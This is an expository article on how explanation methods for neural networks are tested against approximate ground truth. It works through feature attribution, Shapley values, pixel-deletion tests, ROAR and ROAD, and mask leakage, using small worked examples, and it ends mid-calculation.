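# Testing explanation methods for neural networks against approximate ground truth

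## What would it mean for an explanation of a model to be correct?

A neural network uses learned numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output, and a large network has billions of them. An engineer with access to the network can print every weight and repeat every multiplication, and still be unable to say why it turned down one loan application and approved the next. Explanation methods produce a shorter account, such as a map of the pixels that mattered or a list of the training examples behind an answer. People rely on these accounts to find faults in a model, look for hidden bias and give applicants reasons, but it is surprisingly hard to establish whether the accounts are right.

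### Attribution to features, training data and internal parts

Feature attribution scores each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) for its contribution to a model's output. Suppose a hospital trains a small model to raise a fever alarm. The hospital's software records each temperature reading as +1 if it is high and −1 if it is normal, and stores it twice, in two identical columns. The two values are equally common, so each column averages 0. The correct output always equals the reading. The trained model outputs the first column and ignores the second, so its formula is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For a feverish patient, the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1, and an attribution has to divide that 1 between the two columns.

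The simplest method is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes very slightly. For the alarm it gives (1, 0). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed that it can fail on a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is 0, although the feature produced the entire rise. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real input, and multiplies each feature's average gradient along that line by how much that feature changed. The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the two inputs. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced, averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added. The alarm's gradient is the same everywhere, so both methods also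 give (1, 0), with (0, 0) as the neutral input for Integrated Gradients.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among players. Applied to a model, they give each feature the average change in output when it is added, with features added one at a time in every possible order. The result depends heavily on how the model's output is defined while some features are still missing.

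Training data attribution scores each training example by its effect on the trained model's output. *MAGIC* (2025) defines this as a prediction problem. If we weight every training example, train a model on the weighted data, and measure some property of it, an attribution is an explicit function that predicts that measurement directly from the weights. Exact answers require retraining the model, which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) gives as the reason researchers have largely developed attribution methods and their tests separately.

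Other methods explain an output in terms of the network's internal parts, such as single neurons or groups of them. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) combines this approach with the previous one. Its method identifies internal coordinates shared by a training example and a piece of model behaviour, and researchers can then intervene on those coordinates and observe the effect on the output.

### Faithful and convincing

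Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

The model never reads the second column of the fever table, but an explanation that credits that column would still convince a nurse, because the column holds the patient's temperature and a high temperature is a good reason for an alarm. If the software stopped filling in the first column, the alarm would fail, and an engineer who had believed the explanation would look for the fault in the wrong place. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, illustrate why plausibility and faithfulness are independent. Suppose the explanation stays the same, but the system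 behind it is replaced with one that decides differently. The explanation is as plausible as before, but it may no longer be faithful.

Tests with users cannot establish that an explanation is correct, because an incorrect one can still help them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would be false as an account of what the model had used.

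Early evaluations relied on plausibility for lack of a better test. Smilkov and colleagues noted that no ground truth existed, so they inspected 200 images and judged whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. This is a reasonable check on legibility, but it penalises a faithful map whenever the network uses the background. A likely example is Sundararajan and colleagues' photograph of a cabbage butterfly, where their method also highlighted pixels on the leaf.

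Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that anyone who looks hard enough will always find inputs on which it is wrong. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

### Why nobody can look up the answer

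To check an attribution against the truth, a researcher would have to know which features the model used, and would then not need the attribution. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) open *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with this difficulty, and Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call it the paradox of explanation evaluation in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that asking people for the right answers doesn't solve the problem, because people who do not understand the model can only report what they would have expected it to do.

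Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an experimental test but gave up because, when a score came out badly, they could not tell whether the altered data, the model or the attribution method was at fault. They turned instead to axioms, conditions that any sensible attribution should meet, such as giving zero to a feature on which the function does not depend. Axioms rule out some methods but do not settle every disagreement between the rest. For example, a model might output the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and neutral input (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first number, because that number is the smaller one all along the straight line from the neutral input to the actual input. Shapley values give each number one half, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the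 other seems somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes more generally that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions.

Because the correct explanation is unknown, most researchers test explanation methods against an approximate ground truth instead. One option is to remove features from the trained model's input, without retraining it, and record how its output changes. A second option is to retrain. ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the features that an attribution ranks highest and trains new models on what remains, while the linear datamodeling score compares predicted outputs with those of models retrained on random parts of the training data. A third option is to create a known answer in advance, for instance by teaching a language model invented facts that occur only in known documents.

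These quantities need not agree, even where nothing about the model is hidden.

### Two identical columns and three results

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods differ in just three choices: how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse, and how they summarise the effects. For the fever alarm, we can write out every case. The table gives the output for the feverish patient under three ways of removing a column.

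| Columns kept | Fixed model, missing column set to its average of 0 | Fixed model, missing column inferred from the kept one | New model trained on the kept columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answers differ only in the third row, where the first column has been removed. The fixed model receives (0, 1) and outputs 0. Someone who knows that the columns are copies would infer that the first value was also 1 and expect an output of 1, which statisticians call the conditional expectation. A new model trained without the first column learns to use the second and outputs 1.

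Now suppose we remove one column at a time from the fixed model. Without the first column the output falls from 1 to 0, and without the second it stays at 1, so the importances are (1 − 0, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). An engineer who wants to know which column the running system depends on needs this result.

With retraining, the loss from dropping either column alone is 1 − 1 = 0, which gives (0, 0). A hospital needs this result to decide whether it could build an equally good alarm without one of the columns. It could not drop both, because a model with no columns can only output the average, and the loss would then be 1 − 0 = 1.

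Shapley values with conditional expectations average over the two orders in which the columns can join. If the first column joins first, it raises the expected output from 0 to 1. If it joins second, it adds nothing because the expected output is already 1. Its share is therefore ½ × (1 + 0) = ½, and the same calculation gives ½ for the second column, so the result is (½, ½). These values measure how much a person learns about the output from being told each reading. They do not separately account for which column the model uses, so they would be the same if it read the second column instead of the first.

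Shapley values can be computed from the other columns of the table. With missing values set to the average, the first column gets ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 and the second gets ½ × (0 + 0) = 0, which is (1, 0) again. With retrained models, the result is (½, ½). So the pair of zeros comes from removing the columns one at a time, not from retraining alone.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this duplicate to argue against using conditional expectations. They code the features as 0 and 1, so the unread copy gets ¼ out of a total of ½, the same half share. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object on similar grounds that an auditor who had required a model to ignore some feature could wrongly conclude that the model used it. The problem also arises with an inexact copy. In a variant from *Manifold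 Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), the second feature matches the first only with a certain probability. If the two fever columns agreed nine times in ten, the unread one would still receive an attribution of 0.4.

One argument for the other side is that the fixed model gets its (1, 0) from an input, (0, 1), that no patient could produce. With a more complicated model, nobody knows whether the output for an impossible input means anything. Some people also want the explanation to include the unread feature. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood, where a permitted variable stands in for a forbidden one.

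Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tried both versions on two tasks. For a model of loan default, they let hypothetical applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average. Predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from Shapley values that break the link between features, the version that gives (1, 0) above. For cancer data, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Here the conditional version's ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A loan applicant needs to know about the bank's model, while a biologist wants to learn about the disease and would accept any model that points to the right genes. The disagreement over the duplicate column is largely about which of these people the explanation is for.

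### Four terms for reading a test result

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, commonly in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In the fever table, each column carries one bit about the correct output, and the two together still carry only one. Mutual information is a property of the data, so a column can carry it even if the model never uses that column. The retrained model recovers after losing the first column because it learns to use the second, which the original model ignored.

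Rank correlation compares two orderings and ignores the size of the scores. It is 1 when the orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. If one method ranks four features 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, Spearman's correlation, the usual version, is 0.6. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

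A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In training, it fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples, among other things. Two runs with the same data and different seeds usually give different models. Suppose the alarm is a linear model with one weight for each of the two identical columns. Because the columns are identical, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and training stops when the weights add up to 1. A model that starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.1 ends with 0.7 and 0.3. A model that starts with −0.2 and 0.4 ends with 0.2 and 0.8. Both models are right about every patient, but the faithful attribution is (0.7, 0.3) for the first and (0.2, 0.8) for the second.

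A measurement is repeatable if it gives nearly the same number each time, and valid if the number reflects what the researcher wants to know. Averaging over seeds, as Hooker and colleagues did by training five networks for every setting, improves only repeatability. A researcher could run the retraining test on the fever table a hundred times and get (0, 0) every time. That result is a valid measurement of what the hospital would lose by dropping one column, but as a measurement of which columns the existing alarm uses, it is wrong by the same amount on every run.

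## How does removing features and retraining test an attribution method?

The fever alarm has only two columns, so a table with four rows covers every combination an engineer could remove. A photograph has thousands of pixels, too many to test every combination, so researchers delete the pixels that the attribution method ranks highest and measure how much the model's performance drops.

### Deleting pixels from a fixed model

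Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out an early version of this deletion test for image classifiers, which they left unchanged throughout. Starting with the region that the attribution ranked highest, they filled one 9 × 9 block of pixels after another with random values, and each time recorded the classifier's score for its original answer. They stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image, and calculated the average fall:

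average fall = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, L

Here x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k deletions, L is the number of deletions and f is the score. Suppose two deletions take the score from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.3. The falls from the original score are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and their average is 0.3. Deleting the same two blocks in the opposite order might give scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, with an average fall of 0.37. The second order is better because it starts with the block whose deletion lowers the score more.

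The best of the three methods Samek and colleagues tested was layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels. With one classifier, ranking by gradients beat a random order at first on images like those in the training data, but did worse than random on a different collection of scenes. The researchers suspected that the second collection lay outside the range of images the classifier had been trained to handle.

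In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) plotted the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels deleted, and used the area under the curve as the score. A small area means that the probability fell sharply after few pixels were deleted. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) obtained an area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross, which they interpreted to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier completely stops recognizing the bird. Petsiuk and colleagues also used a reverse test, called insertion, which starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

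Neither test needs a person to mark the important regions, but both use only the order in which the attribution ranks the pixels and ignore the values it assigns them. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) shows four visibly different maps that receive identical scores because they rank the pixels in the same order.

### Images unlike any in the training data

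A photograph with large grey areas is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. Hooker and colleagues objected that when accuracy falls on such images, a researcher cannot tell whether the classifier fails because it lost information it needed or because the images are unusual. Petsiuk and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem, in which the classifier may label an image "balloon" if the restored pixels form an oval on a plain background.

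To measure the effect, Hooker and colleagues deleted 90% of the pixels at random from the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Their classifier was right on 76.68% of the clean images but only 0.5% of the altered ones. New classifiers of the same design, trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing, reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them correctly, but the original classifier could not use it.

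Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs and examined the wrong answers given by ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Its answers drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, and changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first. The researchers then ran a deletion test on explanations from LIME, a method that blacks out regions of the image and fits a simple formula to the resulting outputs. Deleting regions according to random explanations changed the network's answers about as fast as following LIME's explanations. LIME's own use of blacked-out regions may partly explain this.

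The problem depends on the type of network. A vision transformer treats an image as a set of patches, so researchers can leave patches out without replacing them. Explanations computed for such a model clearly beat random ones in the same deletion test. Training ResNet-50 with half the patches missing made its answers much more stable, while similar training hardly changed the transformer. The case for retraining is therefore strongest for convolutional networks, the type that Hooker and colleagues tested.

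Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, did not accept the objection as Hooker and colleagues stated it. They argued that, for a particular trained model, replacing the features is unambiguously what caused the fall, and that a model that had learned to handle such inputs would be a different model.

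Another objection to strange inputs is that they can make an importance score partly reflect the model's initial weights and training settings, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher removes the word by substituting a placeholder that never occurred in the training data. The model's output for the placeholder, which is used to compute the score, then depends largely on those weights and settings.

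Hase and colleagues addressed the problem by training the model from the outset on both complete texts and copies with most of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, and they could then test individual explanations of that model. The method does not help with a model already in use that was not trained this way.

### Retraining on the altered images

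ROAR applies the same idea to new models and leaves the explained model alone. Hooker and colleagues' procedure is:

1. Train a model on the original images and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Rank the pixels within each image from most to least important.
3. Choose a fraction, such as 30%, and replace that share of top-ranked pixels with the channel mean (the average red, green and blue values) in both sets. The labels stay the same.
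4. Train a new model of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
6. Repeat the training several times and average the results, then do the same for other fractions and other rankings.

Lower accuracy after retraining is evidence in favour of the attribution. The new model was trained on images with grey pixels, so their presence alone should no longer cause mistakes. But removing enough pixels lowers accuracy under almost any ranking, so Hooker and colleagues added two controls, a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which ranks pixels by how sharply the brightness changes around them and so picks out edges. A useful attribution should lower accuracy more than either control, since neither uses the explained model.

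They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the deleted pixels held information that the new model could not find elsewhere, and that the original model very likely used that information too. If accuracy does not drop, either the pixels were uninformative to the model or other pixels contained the same information. A large drop is therefore more informative than no drop. The conclusion about the original model is still an inference, which relies on the two models having the same design and related training data.

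### A toy test with 16 features

Hooker and colleagues checked this reasoning on artificial data, where they knew which features were informative. Each example was a list of 16 numbers:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label was 1 if z was positive and 0 otherwise. The lists a and d were fixed, and a was zero except in its first four places, so only four features depended on z. The noise η was shared by the features in proportions set by d, and ε was a little extra noise in each one.

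Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and gave both tests the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed, when the informative ones started to go. They concluded that ROAR had detected a bad ranking that the older test would have scored well.

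The formula also allows a more favorable reading of the older test. A good linear model has to cancel the shared noise, and it can do so with features that contain only that noise. Suppose, in a smaller case, that x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η and x₃ = η. The model x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ recovers z exactly. On its own, x₂ contains no information about the label, but this model depends on it. If we set x₂ to 0, the output becomes z + ½η, and some answers will be wrong. A retrained model could use x₁ − x₃ and still recover z exactly. The early fall in the toy test was therefore at least partly a correct sign of what the fixed model used, while ROAR identified which features held information about the label.

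### The original results

For the main experiment, Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They compared 18 rankings, including the controls, at five levels of removal from 10% to 90%, and trained five networks on each altered dataset. Including the reverse test described below, this required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, with 90% of the pixels removed.

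| Ranking used for removal | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original images) | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
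| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. It did slightly better than random with only 10% of the pixels removed. With 90% removed, all three basic methods did worse than both controls on every dataset, although they had seemed to work when tested without retraining.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad compute the attribution on 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. Ordinary SmoothGrad averages the scores without squaring them and does much worse. On Food 101, networks trained without the 90% of pixels that it ranked highest still reached 83.14% accuracy, less than two points below networks trained on whole images. Squaring a single attribution, with no noisy copies, improved the basic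 methods only to slightly better than random, so squaring alone does not explain the gap.

Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others scattered their deletions more widely, and left the reason to future work. Later researchers have looked for an explanation in the shape of the removed region and the handling of negative scores. The table is best read as a historical result for one network design. Even for that design, the base method that worked best with SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad depended on the dataset. It was gradients on ImageNet and Food 101, and Guided Backprop on Birdsnap.

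### Keeping the top pixels instead

The same experiment included a reverse test, keep-and-retrain. It keeps the highest-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with the mean and trains new networks, so higher accuracy indicates a better ranking. With 10% of the pixels kept on ImageNet, accuracy was 71.03% for Guided Backprop, 63.60% for random selection and 53.38% for VarGrad. The order under ROAR was the opposite. On Birdsnap, VarGrad beat random selection, 55.03% to 37.24%, but Integrated Gradients was higher than both at 62.64%.

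An attribution method can score well under keep-and-retrain and badly under ROAR if it finds pixels that are enough for the right answer but misses many others that would also be enough. Keeping only the pixels it found lets a retrained model do well, but so does removing them, because the model can use the pixels it missed.

Hooker and colleagues put keep-and-retrain in their appendix because most methods scored within a narrow range, which made it a poor way to tell them apart. Cai and colleagues dispute this, arguing that ROAR's wider spread came partly from comparing methods that keep the sign of their scores with methods that discard it. In their own tests, keep-and-retrain separated the methods well.

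### Limits that the method's designers admitted

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the attributions. For this reason, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) leaves ROAR outside its formal framework. The framework covers tests that change the input and measure how a fixed model responds, whereas ROAR retrains the model.

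The ROAR paper also acknowledges that redundant features can hide one another, as the fever alarm's two columns do. It proposes removing features at several levels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, as in the toy data. This works if the ranking eventually reaches all the copies, but a faithful ranking need not place the copies next to each other. Suppose we add a third column to the fever table, the patient's bed number, and the alarm still reads only the first column. A faithful attribution is (1, 0, 0). If the tie for second place goes to the bed number, deleting the top two columns leaves the copy of the temperature, and a retrained alarm is right every time. An attribution of (½, ½, 0) deletes both temperature columns, and the retrained alarm can only guess. ROAR would score the second attribution higher, although the original alarm never reads the second column.

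Hooker and colleagues knew that when a model ignores some of its inputs, even a random ranking of features can beat the best possible one. They suggested recomputing the attribution after each retraining, but this required too much computation at their scale. They also thought it unnecessary for deep networks, where every input can contribute to the output. Cai and colleagues are less confident, because a trained network can also leave informative features unused when they are redundant.

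Another limitation, as Hase and colleagues point out, is that ROAR judges a large set of explanations at once. It yields one accuracy for a method on a dataset, so a loan applicant could not use it to check whether the explanation in her letter is right.

### ROAR in recent work

Sarpong and Commey still consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for distribution shift, though the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments. A typical use is to support a new method. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that using its method to remove half the pixels from images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, lowered the accuracy of retrained models to about 30%, well below the result for rival methods. The paper presents this as proof that its method best identifies the features essential to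 the model's decisions. The accuracy of retrained models supports that claim only indirectly, because the claim is about the original model.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) adapts the procedure to tables of data, including census records and credit card defaults. It averages the attributions over all the training examples to get a single ranking, then replaces the top-ranked columns with their means in every row. Retraining takes less compute on such data, but the score evaluates only the overall ranking, not the explanation of any one person's result.

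The basic methods also did poorly when the test was repeated. In November 2025, Cai and colleagues ran ROAR with three other network designs, removing 90% of the pixels and averaging over five trainings. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 78.62% after random removal and 97.02% after removal by Integrated Gradients. On CIFAR-10, it was 63.34% and 79.54%. Gradients and SmoothGrad also did worse than random on both datasets. On STL-10, a set of photographs, accuracy was 60.19% after random removal and 60.66% after removal by Integrated Gradients, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of the random result. Integrated Gradients was the worst of the three methods on MNIST and the best on STL-10. Cai and colleagues attribute these results more to the test than to the methods, and much of the distortion to informative pixels with negative scores, which ROAR leaves in the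 image.

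## Can the shape of the removed region decide the score?

ROAR fills every removed pixel with the same colour, so the retrained models can learn from the positions of the gaps as well as from the remaining pixels. The gaps also differ in shape, because some attribution methods select scattered dots and others select solid patches. The position or shape of the gaps can change a method's score for reasons that have little to do with how well the method explains the original model.

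### Reading the class from the mask

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A reasonable attribution ranks the object's pixels highest, so ROAR replaces them with grey. A new model trained on the altered images can still classify every image correctly from the position of the grey patch. Because accuracy does not fall, the attribution gets a bad score. Rong and colleagues call this class information leakage.

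They analyse it with mutual information, which they use as a stand-in for the accuracy that a retrained model could reach. With two equally common classes, an image that carries I bits about the class allows an accuracy of at least (1 + I)/2. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class in the altered image, which decides the outcome of the test. The first term on the right, the feature information, is the quantity researchers want. It is what the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask. The second term, the mask information, is the information about the class in the mask alone. The last term, a correction that Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image.

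In the left-or-right task, the class carries one bit. Suppose the mask covers the object exactly and the background is the same everywhere. The feature information is 0 because the background contains no information about the class, and the mask information is 1 because the mask's position shows which side the object was on. With a grey fill, the mask is visible in the altered image, so the correction is 0. The outcome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and a retrained model can be right every time. With the same attribution but a fill that matched the background perfectly, the altered image would show an empty scene. Knowing the mask would then add the whole bit, so the correction would be 1, the outcome would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and a retrained model could only guess.

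When the mask information is larger than the correction, retrained accuracy is higher than the remaining pixels alone would support. In ROAR, high accuracy counts against a method, so this leakage worsens the score of a method whose masks follow the object. In the reverse test, which keeps the top pixels and removes the rest, high accuracy counts in the method's favor, so the same leakage improves its score. Rong and colleagues describe a map that starts masking at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. The map has nothing to do with which pixels matter, but a retrained model could identify the class from the mask, giving the map a perfect score in the reverse test.

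### How much real masks reveal

To see whether this happens in practice, Rong and colleagues computed eight attributions for CIFAR-10 images, using the plain, SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. They then trained a network on the masks alone, which record only which pixels were removed and which were kept. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the network identified the class almost 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

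A second network labelled each pixel of an altered image as original or filled in, and it was almost never wrong when the fill was the mean colour. The correction term must therefore be close to 0, and a retrained model could use nearly all the information in the mask.

The 80% result shows that replacing pixels with a flat colour does not remove the information in their arrangement. If an attribution picks out the pixels of a frog, the mask will look like a frog and a network can recognise the outline, so the result does not mean that the masks were bad explanations.

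### ROAD: filling the gaps from neighbouring pixels

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), keeps the masks but makes them harder to find by filling in the missing pixels with a method they call noisy linear imputation. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the method estimates each missing pixel as a weighted average of the eight around it, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the estimate is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where neighbours are missing too, the method writes one equation for each missing pixel and solves them all together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to spot pixels that exactly equal the average of their neighbours.

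They compared rankings of the eight attributions under different versions of the test. The table gives the rank correlations on CIFAR-10.

| Rankings compared | Mean colour as fill | Neighbouring pixels as fill |
|---|---|---|
| top pixels removed first and bottom pixels removed first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| top pixels removed first and bottom pixels removed first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
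| with and without retraining, top pixels removed first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| with and without retraining, bottom pixels removed first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The two removal orders gave unrelated rankings when the fill was the mean colour. Among the four versions of Integrated Gradients, for example, the SmoothGrad version ranked last under one order and first under the other, but it ranked first under both with the new fill.

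Retraining now made little difference to the ranking, so Rong and colleagues dropped it. ROAD tests the original model on the filled-in images. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds, about 99% less than the 3,903 seconds ROAR took on the same hardware.

The rankings with and without retraining may agree, but the accuracies differ. With half the pixels removed according to the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, a retrained network reached 67.5% accuracy on the filled-in images, while the original network reached only 45.6%. The new fill reduces the problem of unfamiliar images but doesn't eliminate it.

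The agreement between removal orders also did not fully carry over to Food-101. With retraining, it rose from −0.26 to 0.26, but without retraining, as in ROAD, it fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' results on this dataset were often so close that small differences could change the ranking.

Another of their experiments makes it less certain that leakage caused the disagreement. They filled the gaps with a generative network, which hid the masks even better than the neighbour averages did. If leakage were the main cause, the two removal orders should have agreed more closely, but their correlation on CIFAR-10 was 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. The generative network sometimes added false details, such as new patterns on a dog's coat, which may have distorted the results in a different way.

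Agreement also does not prove that either ranking is right. Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement may be undesirable, because one method might be especially good at finding the pixels that do not matter.

### Other ways to stop the leak

*Hide&Seek* (2026) argues that leakage becomes impossible if the replacement values are drawn from their distribution given the remaining pixels, because the filled-in images would then have the same distribution as real ones. But the calculation treats the set of kept pixels as fixed, whereas an attribution method selects those pixels based on the image. Suppose every image in the left-or-right task contains an object, and the attribution method removes the half that contains it. If the remaining right half is empty, an ideal fill would put a new object on the left. The image would look natural, and a retrained model would still identify the correct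 side every time.

A more drastic solution is to choose the masks independently of the image and its class, as *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) does, so that the mask information is exactly 0. But the attribution then no longer decides what to remove, so the test has to use the attribution scores in some other way.

Information can leak even without a mask. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) subtracted each image's attribution map from the image. Before retraining, they used a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to make the result look natural. When they skipped the diffusion step, every attribution method scored worse than a random one, and the retrained networks relied on grid-like traces of the subtracted maps.

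Park and colleagues also ran ROAR and a version of ROAD with retraining on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. Every attribution method did worse than random under both tests. The researchers blame redundancy among the pixels, which a better way of filling in removed pixels cannot eliminate.

### Smoothing a finished map

Leakage depends on what the mask reveals. Masks of different shapes also destroy different amounts of information, even when they remove the same number of pixels.

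Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered finished attribution maps before running ROAR. One alteration was Gaussian smoothing, which replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. The other was max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest one in the surrounding 3 × 3 square. Both blur the map, so the top-ranked pixels clump together, and neither uses the image, the label or the model.

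They tested nine attribution or control maps on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photographs of birds), removing 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels. This gave 81 comparisons each for smoothing and max-pooling, with every accuracy averaged over five trials. Smoothing improved the mean ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the mean ROAD score in 78. Max-pooling improved them in 74 and 76. ROAD changes how the removed pixels are filled in, but the attribution map still determines the shape of the removed region.

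The counts give only the direction of the change, not its size, which Song and colleagues say was sometimes small. The 81 comparisons share datasets and networks, so they are not independent. The exception to the pattern was Grad-CAM, a method that computes its scores from the network's internal feature maps. These have fewer pixels than the image, so Grad-CAM's maps are already coarse, and blurring them had no consistent effect.

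### What the data-processing inequality proves

Song and colleagues interpret these results with the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Let A be the original map, Ã the altered map, X the image, and Z the model together with the choice of attribution method. Since the alteration uses only A, and perhaps some random numbers,

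I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

For a given image, the smoothed map contains at most as much information about the model as the original map, but its ROAR score is usually better. Song and colleagues conclude that a better score alone is not evidence that a map contains more information about the model.

They also construct a case where the score improves even though the map loses all its information about the model. An image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its label is the value of the first. Z is the pixel that the model treats as important, and it is equally likely to be either one. The map is (2, 1) if Z is the first pixel and (1, 2) if it is the second. ROAR removes the higher-ranked pixel by setting it to 0.

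Song and colleagues give the result in terms of mutual information, but we can also work out the accuracy. There are four equally likely cases:

| Pixel removed | Value of the other pixel | Altered image | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| first | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| second | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| second | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The best retrained model predicts 1 for (1, 0) and is always correct. For (0, 1), either prediction is correct half the time. The image (0, 0) appears in two of the four cases, and its label is 0 three quarters of the time, so the model predicts 0. Its accuracy is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ½ + ½ × ¾ = 75%.

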